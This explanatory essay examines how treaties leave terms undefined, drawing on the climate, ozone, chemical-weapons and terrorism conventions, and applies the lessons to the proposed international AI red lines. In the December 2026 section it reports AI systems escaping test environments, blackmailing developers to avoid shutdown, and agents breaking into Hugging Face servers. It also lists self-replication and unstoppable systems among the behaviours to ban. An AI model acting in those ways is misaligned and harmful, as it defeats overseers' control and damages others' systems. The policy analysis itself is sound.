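# Leaving Treaty Terms Undefined: Framework Conventions and AI Red Lines

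## Undefined treaty terms and the proposed AI red lines

An undefined treaty term is a word or phrase that states adopt in a binding agreement without settling what it means or where its threshold lies. Such terms are common in international law. The 1992 climate convention, for example, aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference with the climate but does not say what counts as dangerous. This practice is relevant to the newer debate over artificial intelligence (AI), in which scientists, campaigners and senior United Nations officials are urging states to prohibit certain AI behaviours and uses by international agreement. One objection is that nobody can yet define what they want to ban.

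The objection has some force. A government that accepts a ban needs to know what its companies must stop doing, and an inspector needs something to measure. A ban with no agreed content could also let every member declare itself compliant. Supporters of the idea admit that the work is unfinished. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report from a non-profit that helps run the main campaign, describes closed-door sessions on "building a shared understanding of unacceptable AI risks" and on diplomatic routes to measurable thresholds. But the objection also depends on the assumption that states must define terms before they agree to a treaty, and states have sometimes agreed first and defined terms later. Whether they could do so for AI depends on how such treaties come about and on what their drafters leave open.

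### Treaties made in stages

A framework convention is a binding treaty that sets out aims and general duties, creates institutions, and leaves the details to later agreements, decisions or national law. A protocol is a later treaty under that convention. It adds specific duties and binds only the states that join it. The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the regular meeting where member states review the treaty and may develop its meaning.

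The climate treaties show how these parts work. According to *Global Climate Change Governance*, a history from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and it entered into force in 1994. The COP first met in 1995 and opened talks on a protocol. In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, under which developed countries were to cut their emissions to an average of 5.2% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012.

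Adopting a treaty text does not bind any state to it. A state that signs a treaty signals support and, under the general law of treaties, must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. It accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it, often after a vote in parliament. The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together produced 55% of that group's emissions, and this took more than seven years. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. President George W. Bush objected to one of its clear terms, that developing countries such as China had no duty to cut emissions, which he said would give them an unfair economic advantage.

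Climate conferences adopt decisions by consensus, meaning that no vote is held and no state formally objects. A state can let through a text it dislikes, but a few determined objectors can block it. In Copenhagen in 2009, leaders of the major economies and coalitions reached a deal behind closed doors. Several developing countries that felt shut out then blocked its formal adoption, and the conference only "took note" of the Copenhagen Accord. The consensus rule gives drafters a reason to look for wording that no state needs to object to.

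### Constructive ambiguity

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording that drafters deliberately leave vague or open to two readings so that parties who disagree can sign the same text. IISD, citing the climate-governance scholar Joyeeta Gupta, reports that "intentionally ambiguous wording" helped the climate convention through adoption and into force. It gives equal credit to the absence of binding emission targets. Because the convention had both features, we cannot tell from this case how much the wording achieved by itself.

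Writers usually credit the phrase "constructive ambiguity" to Henry Kissinger, who ran much of American foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford. There is better evidence that he used the technique than that he coined the name. The Nixon Foundation, presenting the negotiation scholar James Sebenius's book on Kissinger, puts the heading "Constructive Ambiguity" over a passage about his use of language to break an impasse. Because other people chose that label for his method, it is weaker evidence that he coined the phrase than a dated remark of his own would be.

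The Japan Times' *Beijing flubs art of ambiguity in Nobel affair* (2010) counts Kissinger among the main practitioners of deliberate ambiguity and gives an example from 1979. The United States said that it "recognizes" the government in Beijing as the sole legal government of China, but only "acknowledges" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China. This wording noted China's claim without endorsing it. Without it, the article argues, the two governments might not have been able to establish diplomatic relations. Kissinger had left office two years before, but the Shanghai communiqué he negotiated in 1972 already used "acknowledges".

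### Four kinds of undefined wording

Treaty language can be unsettled in four ways that leave quite different work for later, though people tend to call them all ambiguous. The climate treaties contain an example of each.

Some words are vague because people roughly agree on what they mean but not on exactly where they stop applying. The 2015 Paris Agreement commits governments to holding global warming "well below 2°C". Warming of 1.5°C would clearly meet this and 1.99°C clearly would not, but it is unclear from the text whether 1.8°C would. Better climate science will not resolve this, because the uncertainty is about what "well below" means. Either someone has to set a threshold, or the parties have to accept not having one.

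Other terms have two rival readings, each of which may be fairly definite but held by different parties. All members of the climate convention agreed that developed countries "should take the lead". The American climate lawyer Susan Biniaz has recorded that they disagreed on whether the reason was those countries' historical responsibility for emissions, their greater capabilities, or both. If the lead follows from past emissions, it stays with the old industrial countries for a long time. If it follows from capability, a developing country that grows rich should take on more. After 2007, when negotiators discussed whether some developing countries should "graduate" to firmer commitments, many developing countries, especially the wealthier ones, responded by citing historical responsibility. The phrase had allowed everyone to join the convention without settling this disagreement, which remained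 unresolved fifteen years later.

A third option is for negotiators to postpone the definition openly, stating in the treaty that it is missing and who will supply it. The Kyoto Protocol created three mechanisms for trading and offsetting emissions without the detailed rules needed to operate them. Governments adopted those rules, the Marrakesh Accords, in 2001, four years after the protocol. A treaty can operate indefinitely with a vague term, but members who postpone a definition have promised to write it, and a state that ratifies before then does so without knowing what the definition will be.

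Finally, a treaty can let each state define a term for itself. Every party to the Paris Agreement must submit a "nationally determined contribution" every five years, each more ambitious than the last. Each country decides what goes into its own, so no later conference needs to settle the meaning. The drawback is that the combined pledges can be too weak. The UN Environment Programme calculated in 2019 that carrying out the pledges would still lead to more than 3°C of warming.

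A drafter can leave a treaty term undefined in three ways. Leaving a word vague relies on most cases being obvious. Postponing the definition relies on a future conference being able to agree, possibly under the same consensus rule that made the word hard to define. If the drafter uses a phrase with two rival readings, there is no reason to expect that time or evidence will help settle the meaning.

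### What the red lines would prohibit

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines AI red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This public appeal, managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, was launched at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The appeal asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them operational, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

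Its organisers sort their examples into two groups. Prohibitions on uses concern what people may do with AI:

- handing nuclear launch decisions to an AI system, a point on which the United States and China have already stated a common position
- using weapons that kill without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating child sexual abuse material, or manipulating minors
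- manipulating large populations with systems more persuasive than human experts

Prohibitions on behaviours concern what the systems themselves can do. The examples are the uncontrolled release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack, systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction, systems that can replicate or "significantly" improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and systems that their operators cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them. The division between the groups is loose, because releasing a cyberattack agent is a human act and all of these rules would in practice bind developers and governments.

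The objection about definitions applies more to some of these items than others. Many legal systems already define child sexual abuse material, and it is fairly clear what it means for a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. "Meaningful human control" is vague, even more so than "well below 2°C", because it has no number attached. "Significantly improving" could mean a model that tunes its own settings or one that designs its successor, and those are very different things to prohibit. States could easily agree on the phrase but disagree on nearly every case.

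The organisers endorse no particular red line and say that "scientific-diplomatic dialogues" will have to produce the definitions. This postponement is in tension with the appeal's demand for red lines that are "clear and verifiable". The two are compatible if the appeal describes the finished agreement and the dialogues are the way to reach it, but that leaves very little time for the dialogues before the end of 2026.

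Some convergence may exist already. The organisers report that the same six areas came up independently in each of six workshops held in five countries: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and children's safety. The campaign convened these workshops itself, so some agreement was to be expected. The agreement is also only about topics, and two governments can both list "loss of control" but mean different things by it.

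Earlier proposals dealt with the problem in other ways. A 2021 report from the UN human rights office recommended banning AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. The recommendation names no technology and relies on existing law to set the boundary, so it inherits any disputes over that law. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the report as a foundation for later red-line advocacy. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (March 2024), the product of a dialogue among leading scientists, called for limits on systems that replicate or evolve without human oversight.

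At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which they would regard severe risks as intolerable. Each company sets its own thresholds, much as each country sets its own nationally determined contribution under the Paris Agreement. The red-lines campaign accepts that the companies' definitions would have to be harmonised and strengthened before they could serve as common limits.

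### The position in December 2026

States have not agreed on international red lines, and less than four weeks remain in the year. The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is binding, but it is not the list of prohibitions that the campaign wants. Political attention has grown. UN News' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at this year's high-level week of the General Assembly, up from three in 2017.

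In his *opening statement* (2026) to the Human Rights Council on 7 September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked the countries that host AI, and those in its supply chains, to "come together around agreed red lines" as a minimum, with independent verification. He did not list the red lines, but he said that an AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, is "too powerful". AFP's *AI could pose 'existential risk to humanity'* (2026) described this as an apparent allusion to the disclosure in July that OpenAI agents had escaped controlled environments and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. Türk was in effect defining by example, which helps people recognise clear cases but gives them little guidance on doubtful ones.

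A week later he published an open letter. UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that in the letter he called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and urged states that host frontier AI companies to make the companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights checks. States could impose all of this before anyone had defined a red line, although they would also need to define "serious incident".

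António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has preferred other words. On 16 September he told reporters that isolated and unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem, and that states needed a shared understanding of when powerful systems require stronger safeguards (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He made his main appeal on 23 November, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, where he called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks, with independent oversight.

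Reports differ on how much Guterres wanted and how soon. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged states to develop the framework within a year, while allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, says he asked them to begin discussions. A "multilateral framework" could be a framework convention, another kind of treaty, a resolution or a looser arrangement, and a government may support the phrase without having chosen among them.

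He was more specific the next day in the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier AI systems and common methods to evaluate their risks. He also insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and repeated his call for negotiations on a binding instrument covering lethal autonomous weapons. His points on nuclear and autonomous weapons overlap with items on the campaign's list.

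Neither the AI industry as a whole nor the US government, its most important host, has backed binding limits. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. It adds that the agreement President Trump had several executives sign in September relies mainly on self-regulation.

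The campaign's timetable was always less ambitious than its headline demand. Its suggested goal for the end of 2026 is a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint ministerial statement launching them, either of which would only start the drafting of a treaty. Guterres's request, on the more ambitious reading, would run to late 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

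## Deciding whether a term should be left undefined

A drafter who cannot get agreement on a definition should find out why before leaving the term undefined. Waiting helps if scientists are still working out the facts, but much less if governments know the facts and want different things. A government that never wants a definition will be glad to wait. The red-lines campaign expects scientists and diplomats to define its terms in later talks, and they are more likely to succeed for some items on its list than for others.

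### Why a definition may be missing

A treaty may leave a term undefined because nobody yet knows where the danger starts. The negotiators of the 1992 climate convention could not have specified a safe level of warming, because scientists had not agreed on one. Postponing the definition makes sense in such cases if research is likely to narrow the answer and an institution is responsible for acting on the results. Research can supply only part of the definition, though. Scientists can estimate how much coastline a given amount of warming would flood, but governments have to decide whether that loss counts as "dangerous".

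Governments may also know the facts but disagree about what matters, as they did over why developed countries "should take the lead" on climate. Waiting to define the term then helps only if the parties' interests change. A drafter will usually do better to break the term up and seek agreement on the particular acts that all sides condemn.

Some governments want a term left undefined so that they can sign the treaty, take the credit and carry on as before. A drafter can test for this motive by offering a loose word together with an independent body to interpret it. A government looking for a loophole has much more reason to refuse the body than one that is merely unsure of the facts. The test is imperfect because some states refuse outside interpreters on principle. A government may also resist a strict definition because it lacks the inspectors and laboratories to meet it, which is easy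 to mistake for bad faith.

Technology can also change in ways that a definition does not cover. Waiting to define the term does not solve this, because the technology will keep changing. A word that is general without being vague does help. A park rule against "vehicles" covers machines invented later, whereas a rule against horse-drawn carriages would have missed the car. With a vague word like "dangerous", each new invention gives people one more thing to disagree about. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention combines a general rule with a detailed list. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, so the ban covers a newly invented poison at once. A separate schedule names the substances that inspectors watch most closely. After the 2018 attack with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the members added agents of that family to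 the schedule and left the general rule unchanged.

An AI red line that named particular model sizes or training methods would need constant revision. A red line against "systems that replicate themselves without authorisation" would need less revision, because it describes what a system does and leaves open how engineers built it.

Most disputed terms are disputed for more than one of these reasons. The campaign's phrase about systems that "significantly" improve themselves is an example. Researchers cannot yet say which improvements would lead to a loss of control, and the techniques keep changing. A government whose companies hope to automate their own research also has a motive for keeping the word vague. A technical panel could help with the facts but would not remove that motive.

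### What theory predicts about precision

The best-known account of the trade-off is by the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in their 2000 article *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*. According to Dominic Ricottone's wiki, they grade agreements by obligation (whether the rule binds), precision, and delegation (whether the parties give somebody the authority to interpret and implement the rule). Hard law is binding, delegates that authority, and is either precise or can be made precise by whoever holds the authority.

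The "or" in that definition matters to a drafter because a binding treaty with an undefined term can still be hard law if a court or a conference has the power to fill the gap. If nobody has that power, the term stays soft even though the treaty is binding. It therefore makes little sense to leave a term undefined without deciding who will interpret it. Abbott and Snidal do not regard soft law as a failure, pointing out that it is easier to conclude, requires governments to give up less sovereignty, and lets them compromise while they are still uncertain.

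Loose wording may also cause breaches that nobody intended. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states often breach treaties without deliberately deciding to. The other causes they identify include ambiguous language and a government's limited capacity to do what it promised. If they are right, many breaches call for a clearer text or an authoritative reading rather than sanctions.

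They start by assuming that states generally mean to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove it. They ask, for example, how a statistician should weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They adopt the assumption because it is useful for improving compliance. That is a fair reason, but it makes their account a poor guide to how a government that wants a loophole will behave.

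Their description of how ministries work is relevant to that government too. Officials who dislike a treaty seldom propose breaking it, because such a proposal carries "a heavy burden of persuasion". Instead, they argue about what the words mean. An undefined term gives them more room to argue, and they can win without anyone in the ministry recommending a violation.

*Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) models the choice of precision as a game. Each country picks a level of policy effort, *p*, such as the rate of a carbon tax, and its emissions fall by *q* = *p* + *λ*. Here *λ* is institutional capacity, meaning how well a government turns policy into results. A country with widespread tax evasion, for example, needs a higher tax to achieve the same cut. Each government knows its own *λ* but can only guess at the others'. Effort costs a country ½*cp*², and each unit of emissions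 cut by any country is worth *b* to every country.

A country that thinks only of itself chooses an effort of *b/c*. If *n* countries ratify a treaty and each takes account of the benefit to the others, the best effort is *nb/c*. The negotiators do not bargain over this effort. They bargain over how precisely to state it, on a scale *a* from 0 (completely vague) to 1 (completely precise). A moderator who wants large cuts, but would be embarrassed by visible breaches, has to weigh one against the other. Each government then weighs its voters, who want the selfish level, against its reputation abroad, to which it gives a weight *r*. Its best choice is:

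*p* = (1 − *γ*)(*b/c*) + *γ*(*nb/c*) − *γλ*, where *γ* = *ar*/(1 + *ar*)

Suppose that ten countries have ratified and that *b* equals *c*, so the selfish effort is 1 and the cooperative effort is 10. Under a completely vague treaty, *γ* is zero and every country does what it would have done without a treaty. Under a completely precise one, a government of average capacity that cares equally about voters and reputation makes an effort of 5.5. Its effort would approach 10 only if reputation outweighed almost everything else. Precision works in this model by making shortfalls visible, so it achieves little unless other governments react to them.

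Treaty scholars describe a "depth–participation dilemma", in which precise and demanding treaties attract fewer members. Kassab and Zaki find that whether this happens depends on who is negotiating. Each country that ratifies raises the standard for all the others, because the cooperative effort grows with the number of members. If most of the negotiating countries have capable institutions, precision attracts them because it holds members to that higher standard. If capacity is spread evenly from weak to strong, or many of the countries have weak institutions, precision drives members away, as the dilemma predicts.

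The prediction for groups of mostly weak states is shaky. In an earlier conference paper with the same title, Kassab (2020) concluded that such groups, like groups of rich countries, would reach more precise agreements as their membership grew. The October working paper reversed this prediction. Both versions conclude that a precise treaty suits countries of similar, high capacity, and that an even spread of capacity pushes drafters toward vagueness. If so, the few states that host frontier AI companies could agree on precise limits among themselves more easily than the whole UN membership could.

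### Whether vague treaties gain members and get results

Kassab and Zaki then tested the model on five treaties: the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985), its Montreal Protocol (1987), the climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They scored each from 0 to 2 on six points:

- how exactly it specifies pollutants and a timetable
- numerical targets
- the mechanism for carrying it out
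- reporting and review
- sanctions
- incentives for developing countries

Montreal and Kyoto each score 10 out of a possible 12, Paris scores 5, and Vienna and the climate convention each score 4. The index covers much more than wording. For example, a treaty gains points for paying poor countries to comply, whether or not it defines its key terms.

Kassab and Zaki combined these scores with yearly country data from 1980 to 2018 and estimated the chance that a country had ratified each treaty, controlling for the size of its economy, industry's share of it, and fixed differences between countries and years. Countries were more likely to ratify when more others already had, which they call a bandwagon effect. In the combined measure of whether a country had ratified any of the five treaties, ratification was less likely where its institutions differed more from those of existing members. Vagueness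 was associated with less ratification for all five treaties, although the association for the Vienna Convention disappeared once they included all their variables together. Taken at face value, this would mean that making a text vaguer to attract members reduces their number.

The test cannot support that conclusion. To make vagueness differ between countries, Kassab and Zaki multiplied each treaty's vagueness score by 1 if the country had ratified it and by 0 if it had not, so the variable meant to explain ratification already includes it. In the regression covering any of the five treaties, the model with this variable accounts for 98.6% of the variation, and social scientists almost never explain real political decisions that well. The journal version, *Agree to disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2025), covers 1995 to 2018 and reports the same pattern.

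Larger studies of ratification suggest the opposite. Kassab and Zaki describe one by Thomas Bernauer and colleagues of 211 global environmental treaties. It found that precise obligations deterred countries from joining, while clear provisions on monitoring and enforcement did not. Another, by Gabriele Spilker and Vally Koubi, followed 160 countries and 220 agreements from 1950 to 2000. It found that countries were less likely to ratify "hard" treaties, meaning those with at least two of three features: quantitative targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a procedure for disputes. Both studies are better evidence than a sample of five, and they support the drafter's instinct that loose obligations attract members. The first study's result on monitoring also suggests that a drafter can keep a vague duty and add strict reporting without losing many signatures, though Bernauer and colleagues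 suspect that states tolerate monitoring clauses because the clauses are often nominal.

There is much less statistical evidence on whether countries comply with treaties than on whether they join them. Kassab and Zaki found that countries which had ratified vaguer treaties emitted roughly 3% more carbon dioxide for each unit on the study's vagueness scale. The link was statistically significant only in the fuller of two versions of the calculation. Two of the five treaties protect the ozone layer and set no limits on carbon dioxide, so emissions are a poor measure of whether countries comply with them.

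Even with perfect data, a researcher who compares compliance with clear and vague texts would have to count breaches, and breaches of a vague text are hard to identify. A vague treaty can look well obeyed because hardly anything counts as a breach. Court rulings raise a related problem. Jeffrey Staton and Georg Vanberg, whose model of courts Kassab and Zaki adapted, argue that judges sometimes write vaguely to hide a legislature's defiance. If so, judges write clearly when they expect obedience, which would partly explain a finding that clear rulings are better obeyed.

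A treaty may fail to solve the problem it addresses even if every member obeys it. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept to its precise quotas while the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

### Experiments with an uncertain danger line

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties, because the experimenter decides who faces a clear limit. For *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, the economists Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and put them in groups of ten. Each player had 20 poker chips, ten worth €0.10 each and ten worth €1 each, to keep as money or give to a joint project. For every chip that anyone gave, every player received €0.05. If the group gave too few, every player lost a large sum, normally €15. Each player also had a separate €20, so that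 nobody went home in debt.

The players could communicate in a limited way. Each proposed a group total and pledged their own contribution, and everyone saw these figures before giving anything. Neither figure was binding. The groups practised five times with changing members and then played once for real. The instructions did not mention the climate.

Ten groups played with a known threshold of 150 chips and a known loss of €15 for missing it. If each player gives 15 chips, each spends €6 and goes home with €12.50 on top of the €20. If nobody gives anything, each goes home with €4 less than the €20. If the others give their share, a player who gives 10 chips instead of 15 saves €5 but loses €15, so each player wants to pay as long as the others do. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold. In each of the two that failed, one player gave far less than they had pledged.

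Another ten groups knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. All ten avoided the disaster, so uncertainty about how severe it would be did no harm.

The results were very different when the uncertainty was about the threshold. In this version, a computer picked the threshold at random from between 100 and 200 chips after the players had paid. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. With the usual €0.05, a €1 chip returns €0.20 to its giver and €2 to the group as a whole, so each player would like the others to pay. None of the ten groups avoided disaster, and neither did any of the ten that faced uncertainty about both the threshold and the loss.

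The groups with an unknown threshold proposed higher totals than those with a known one. They proposed about 166 chips on average but gave 77, while groups that knew both the threshold and the loss proposed 152 and gave 151. Most players facing an unknown threshold gave less than they had pledged. In the follow-up questionnaire, many said they had used their proposals to encourage others to contribute.

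Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tested how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can face and still cooperate. They compared three narrower ranges with the known threshold and the widest range from the earlier experiment, for a total of five conditions with 100 students in each.

| Where the threshold could lie (chips) | Groups certain to be safe, out of 10 | Average group contribution | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
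|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 150.9 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 153.5 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 117.4 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 112.9 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 77.2 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 condition had a 30% to 80% chance of being safe. In the 140–160 condition, no group reached even 140 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a change in behaviour between these two conditions. A player gains from buying one more €1 chip only if it lowers the expected loss by more than the chip's net cost of €0.95. With €15 at stake, it does so only if the range is narrower than 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The range is 10 chips wide in the 145–155 condition and 20 in the 140–160 condition.

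In the theory behind these games, Barrett says that nature itself enforces the agreement when the range of uncertainty is narrow enough. He told Climate Central that uncertainty about the real climate threshold would have to fall to near zero and never will. The later experiment suggested a slightly looser requirement, since groups coped with a range about 7% as wide as the threshold itself. But cooperation falls sharply once the range is too wide, so research that narrows a wide range to a moderately wide one may not change anyone's behaviour. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups still cooperate more when they know a threshold exists somewhere than when there is none.

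An experiment in which students play once for a few euros can show that an incentive is strong enough to defeat people who want a good result and are free to say so, but not how often governments will fail. The students had the same chips, faced the same loss and knew the exact odds. States differ enormously in what they can pay and what they stand to lose, and they don't know the exact odds. States also meet year after year and can punish one another, as Barrett and Dannenberg themselves point out. They recommend restricting trade with countries that stay outside a treaty, which helped the Montreal Protocol work and gives a country a reason to comply wherever the threshold lies.

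The players in these games were uncertain about nature, whereas an undefined treaty term creates uncertainty about law. Governments can remove the legal uncertainty by choosing a number, as they did for warming at Copenhagen, but that does not reduce the uncertainty about nature. Barrett and Dannenberg noted in 2012 that the pledges made at Copenhagen virtually guaranteed that the world would miss the target. A definition can, however, fix the point at which other states will react. Nobody can say at what level of capability people would lose control of an AI system. A treaty that only required states to avoid "loss of control" would leave them in much the same position as the students facing a threshold between 100 and 200. A cruder rule with a definite limit and a penalty might give each government a reason to stop, even if the limit were some distance from the true danger point. This is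 an inference from the games, which did not test such a rule.

### The terrorism convention that nobody could finish

Members of the United Nations have spent a quarter of a century negotiating a comprehensive convention on international terrorism and have not been able to conclude it. India proposed a draft in 1996, and a General Assembly committee began working through it in 2000. Within a couple of years, delegates had provisional wording for most of the articles.

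Delegates found it harder to agree on whom the treaty should leave out than on how to define the crime. Under the draft, a person commits an offence by unlawfully and intentionally killing or seriously injuring people, or seriously damaging property, in order to intimidate a population or to force a government or an international organisation to do something. One version of the exemption covered the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, because the laws of war already govern them. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim states, wanted to exempt the "parties" to a conflict and to mention foreign occupation, which would have put many armed movements under the laws of war and outside the treaty. Delegates also disagreed over how far the exemption should protect a state's own soldiers. These disputes over wording reflected the conflicts over Palestine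 and Kashmir, which further study could not resolve.

The treaty could not leave "terrorism" undefined, because it was meant to put people on trial. Its members would have to prosecute suspects or extradite them, and a court cannot fairly convict someone of an offence with no agreed definition. The Security Council did something close to this in Resolution 1373, two weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when it ordered all states to treat terrorist acts as serious crimes without defining them. Governments acted quickly, using their own definitions, and some of what they did was abusive. UN human rights experts have since criticised national laws broad enough to catch peaceful opponents.

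States had much more success with treaties on particular acts. They agreed on aircraft hijacking in 1970, hostage-taking in 1979, terrorist bombings in 1997, terrorist financing in 1999 and nuclear terrorism in 2005. Most of these treaties describe conduct without giving a general definition of terrorism. The hijacking convention, for example, covers a person on board an aircraft in flight who unlawfully seizes control of it by force or threat. A prosecutor can apply that without deciding whether the hijacker is a terrorist or a freedom fighter.

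The bombing convention contains an exemption for armed forces very close to the one that helped to block the comprehensive treaty. States probably accepted it there because less was at stake, since the exemption affected only which bombings the treaty covered and left open who was a terrorist. This approach leaves gaps. The bombing convention covers explosives and the release of poisons, germs or radiation, so it does not apply to a gunman who attacks a market.

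Most of the campaign's AI red lines already name particular acts, which is a strength. A ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch resembles the hijacking treaty, while a ban on "unacceptable AI" would repeat the problem with the comprehensive convention on terrorism. Even a narrow treaty could revive the dispute over exemptions, because states will ask whether a ban on AI cyberattacks or mass surveillance binds their own armed forces and intelligence services. Negotiators would not avoid that dispute by adopting a vague definition.

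### A checklist for the drafter

- Name the evidence that would settle the meaning, and who could produce it within a few years. If nobody can, postponing the definition will not produce one.
- Ask the states that resist a definition whether they would accept an independent interpreter or a duty to report. If they refuse both, expect them to use the undefined term as a loophole.
- Check whether the least equipped member could obey a precise rule. If it could not, offer money or a later deadline before loosening the words for everybody.
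- Find out whether courts will punish people under the term. If they will, define it or list the acts.
- Look for a general word that would cover inventions nobody has thought of yet, and put the details in a list that members can amend.
- If the parties cannot agree on the whole term, pick one act that all of them condemn and start with that.

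## Placing the undefined term and setting duties for the meantime

Drafters who leave a term undefined must still choose which clause to put it in, and that choice changes the term's legal effect. The difference shows in what one member could accuse another of breaching on the day the treaty enters into force. If there is nothing, the treaty needs other duties that apply until someone defines the term.

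Some clauses bind nobody, however their terms are defined. Duvic-Paoli, Madariaga and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guide to climate negotiations terminology* that the preamble, where states give their reasons for the treaty, creates no obligations by itself. In the articles, "shall" normally imposes a duty and "should" only recommends. A duty on "each Party" falls on every state separately, while a duty on "all Parties" may be only collective. A vague word in the preamble, or next to a "should", therefore commits a government to very little, but it matters more in the treaty's objective, its scope, a threshold or a prohibition.

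### Four places for an undefined term

The climate convention's most famous undefined term is in its objective, which is to prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". The objective gives no particular state anything to do, so nobody could have accused a state of breaching it on the first day, but it still has some legal effect. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treated the objective as a guide to reading the convention's other provisions. Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues (2024), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook*, add that several national courts have used the Paris Agreement's temperature goals to interpret their own legislation. An undefined objective can gain force over time as judges use it to interpret other provisions.

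A scope term settles whom or what the treaty covers. The climate convention gives "developing country Parties" lighter duties and promises them money, but it does not define the phrase. *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC* (Depledge, 2019) reports that no one else in the international system does either. The drafters avoided the problem by naming countries. Annex I lists those with extra duties on emissions, Annex II lists those of them that must also pay, and in practice every unlisted country counts as developing. So from the first day, a member could accuse a listed country of neglecting its extra duties, and that country could not defend itself by claiming to be a developing country.

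The lists also caused a dispute. In 1992 the drafters put Turkey in both annexes because it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Turkey objected that it was poorer than the others and stayed out of the convention until the members agreed in 2001 to take it off the list of payers. In 2018 it was still asking to leave Annex I, because being listed there made it ineligible for climate finance.

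A term can also set the threshold at which a duty begins. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer requires its members to control activities "should it be found" that these have, or are likely to have, "adverse effects" through changes to the ozone layer. The text in the Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) defines adverse effects as changes with "significant deleterious effects" on health, ecosystems or useful materials, but it leaves "significant" undefined. It also doesn't say who makes the finding. A state that kept producing unlimited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could therefore argue from the first day that nobody had made the finding that would oblige it to act.

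An undefined term matters soonest when it appears in a prohibition. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, but it defines neither "biological agents" nor "protective". From the day the convention took effect, filling a new bomb with anthrax was plainly a breach and keeping a few vials in a vaccine laboratory plainly was not, but states would have argued over accusations about anything in between.

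If a term is too vague to apply even to clear cases, drafters can include the prohibition but delay its effect. The founders of the International Criminal Court did this with the crime of aggression, which the court could not try until its members had agreed on a definition.

### What Article 4 required while "dangerous" had no meaning

An interim duty is an obligation that binds while a key term is still undefined. Article 4 of the climate convention, as given in the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee* (1992), sets several. Every member must compile an inventory of its greenhouse gas emissions, run a national programme to limit climate change and adapt to it, cooperate in research, and report to the conference. A government can do all of this without knowing what level of warming is dangerous. The inventories and the research also produce facts needed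 to decide that level.

The Annex I countries have further duties. Each "shall adopt" national policies that limit its emissions, and each had to submit detailed information on those policies within six months of the convention's entry into force for that country. The convention also contains something close to a target, split across two subparagraphs. The first mentions returning to "earlier levels" of emissions by the end of the decade, and the next gives "the aim of returning" to 1990 levels. According to Depledge, lawyers broadly agree that together these mean 1990 levels by 2000, and that an "aim" is not legally binding.

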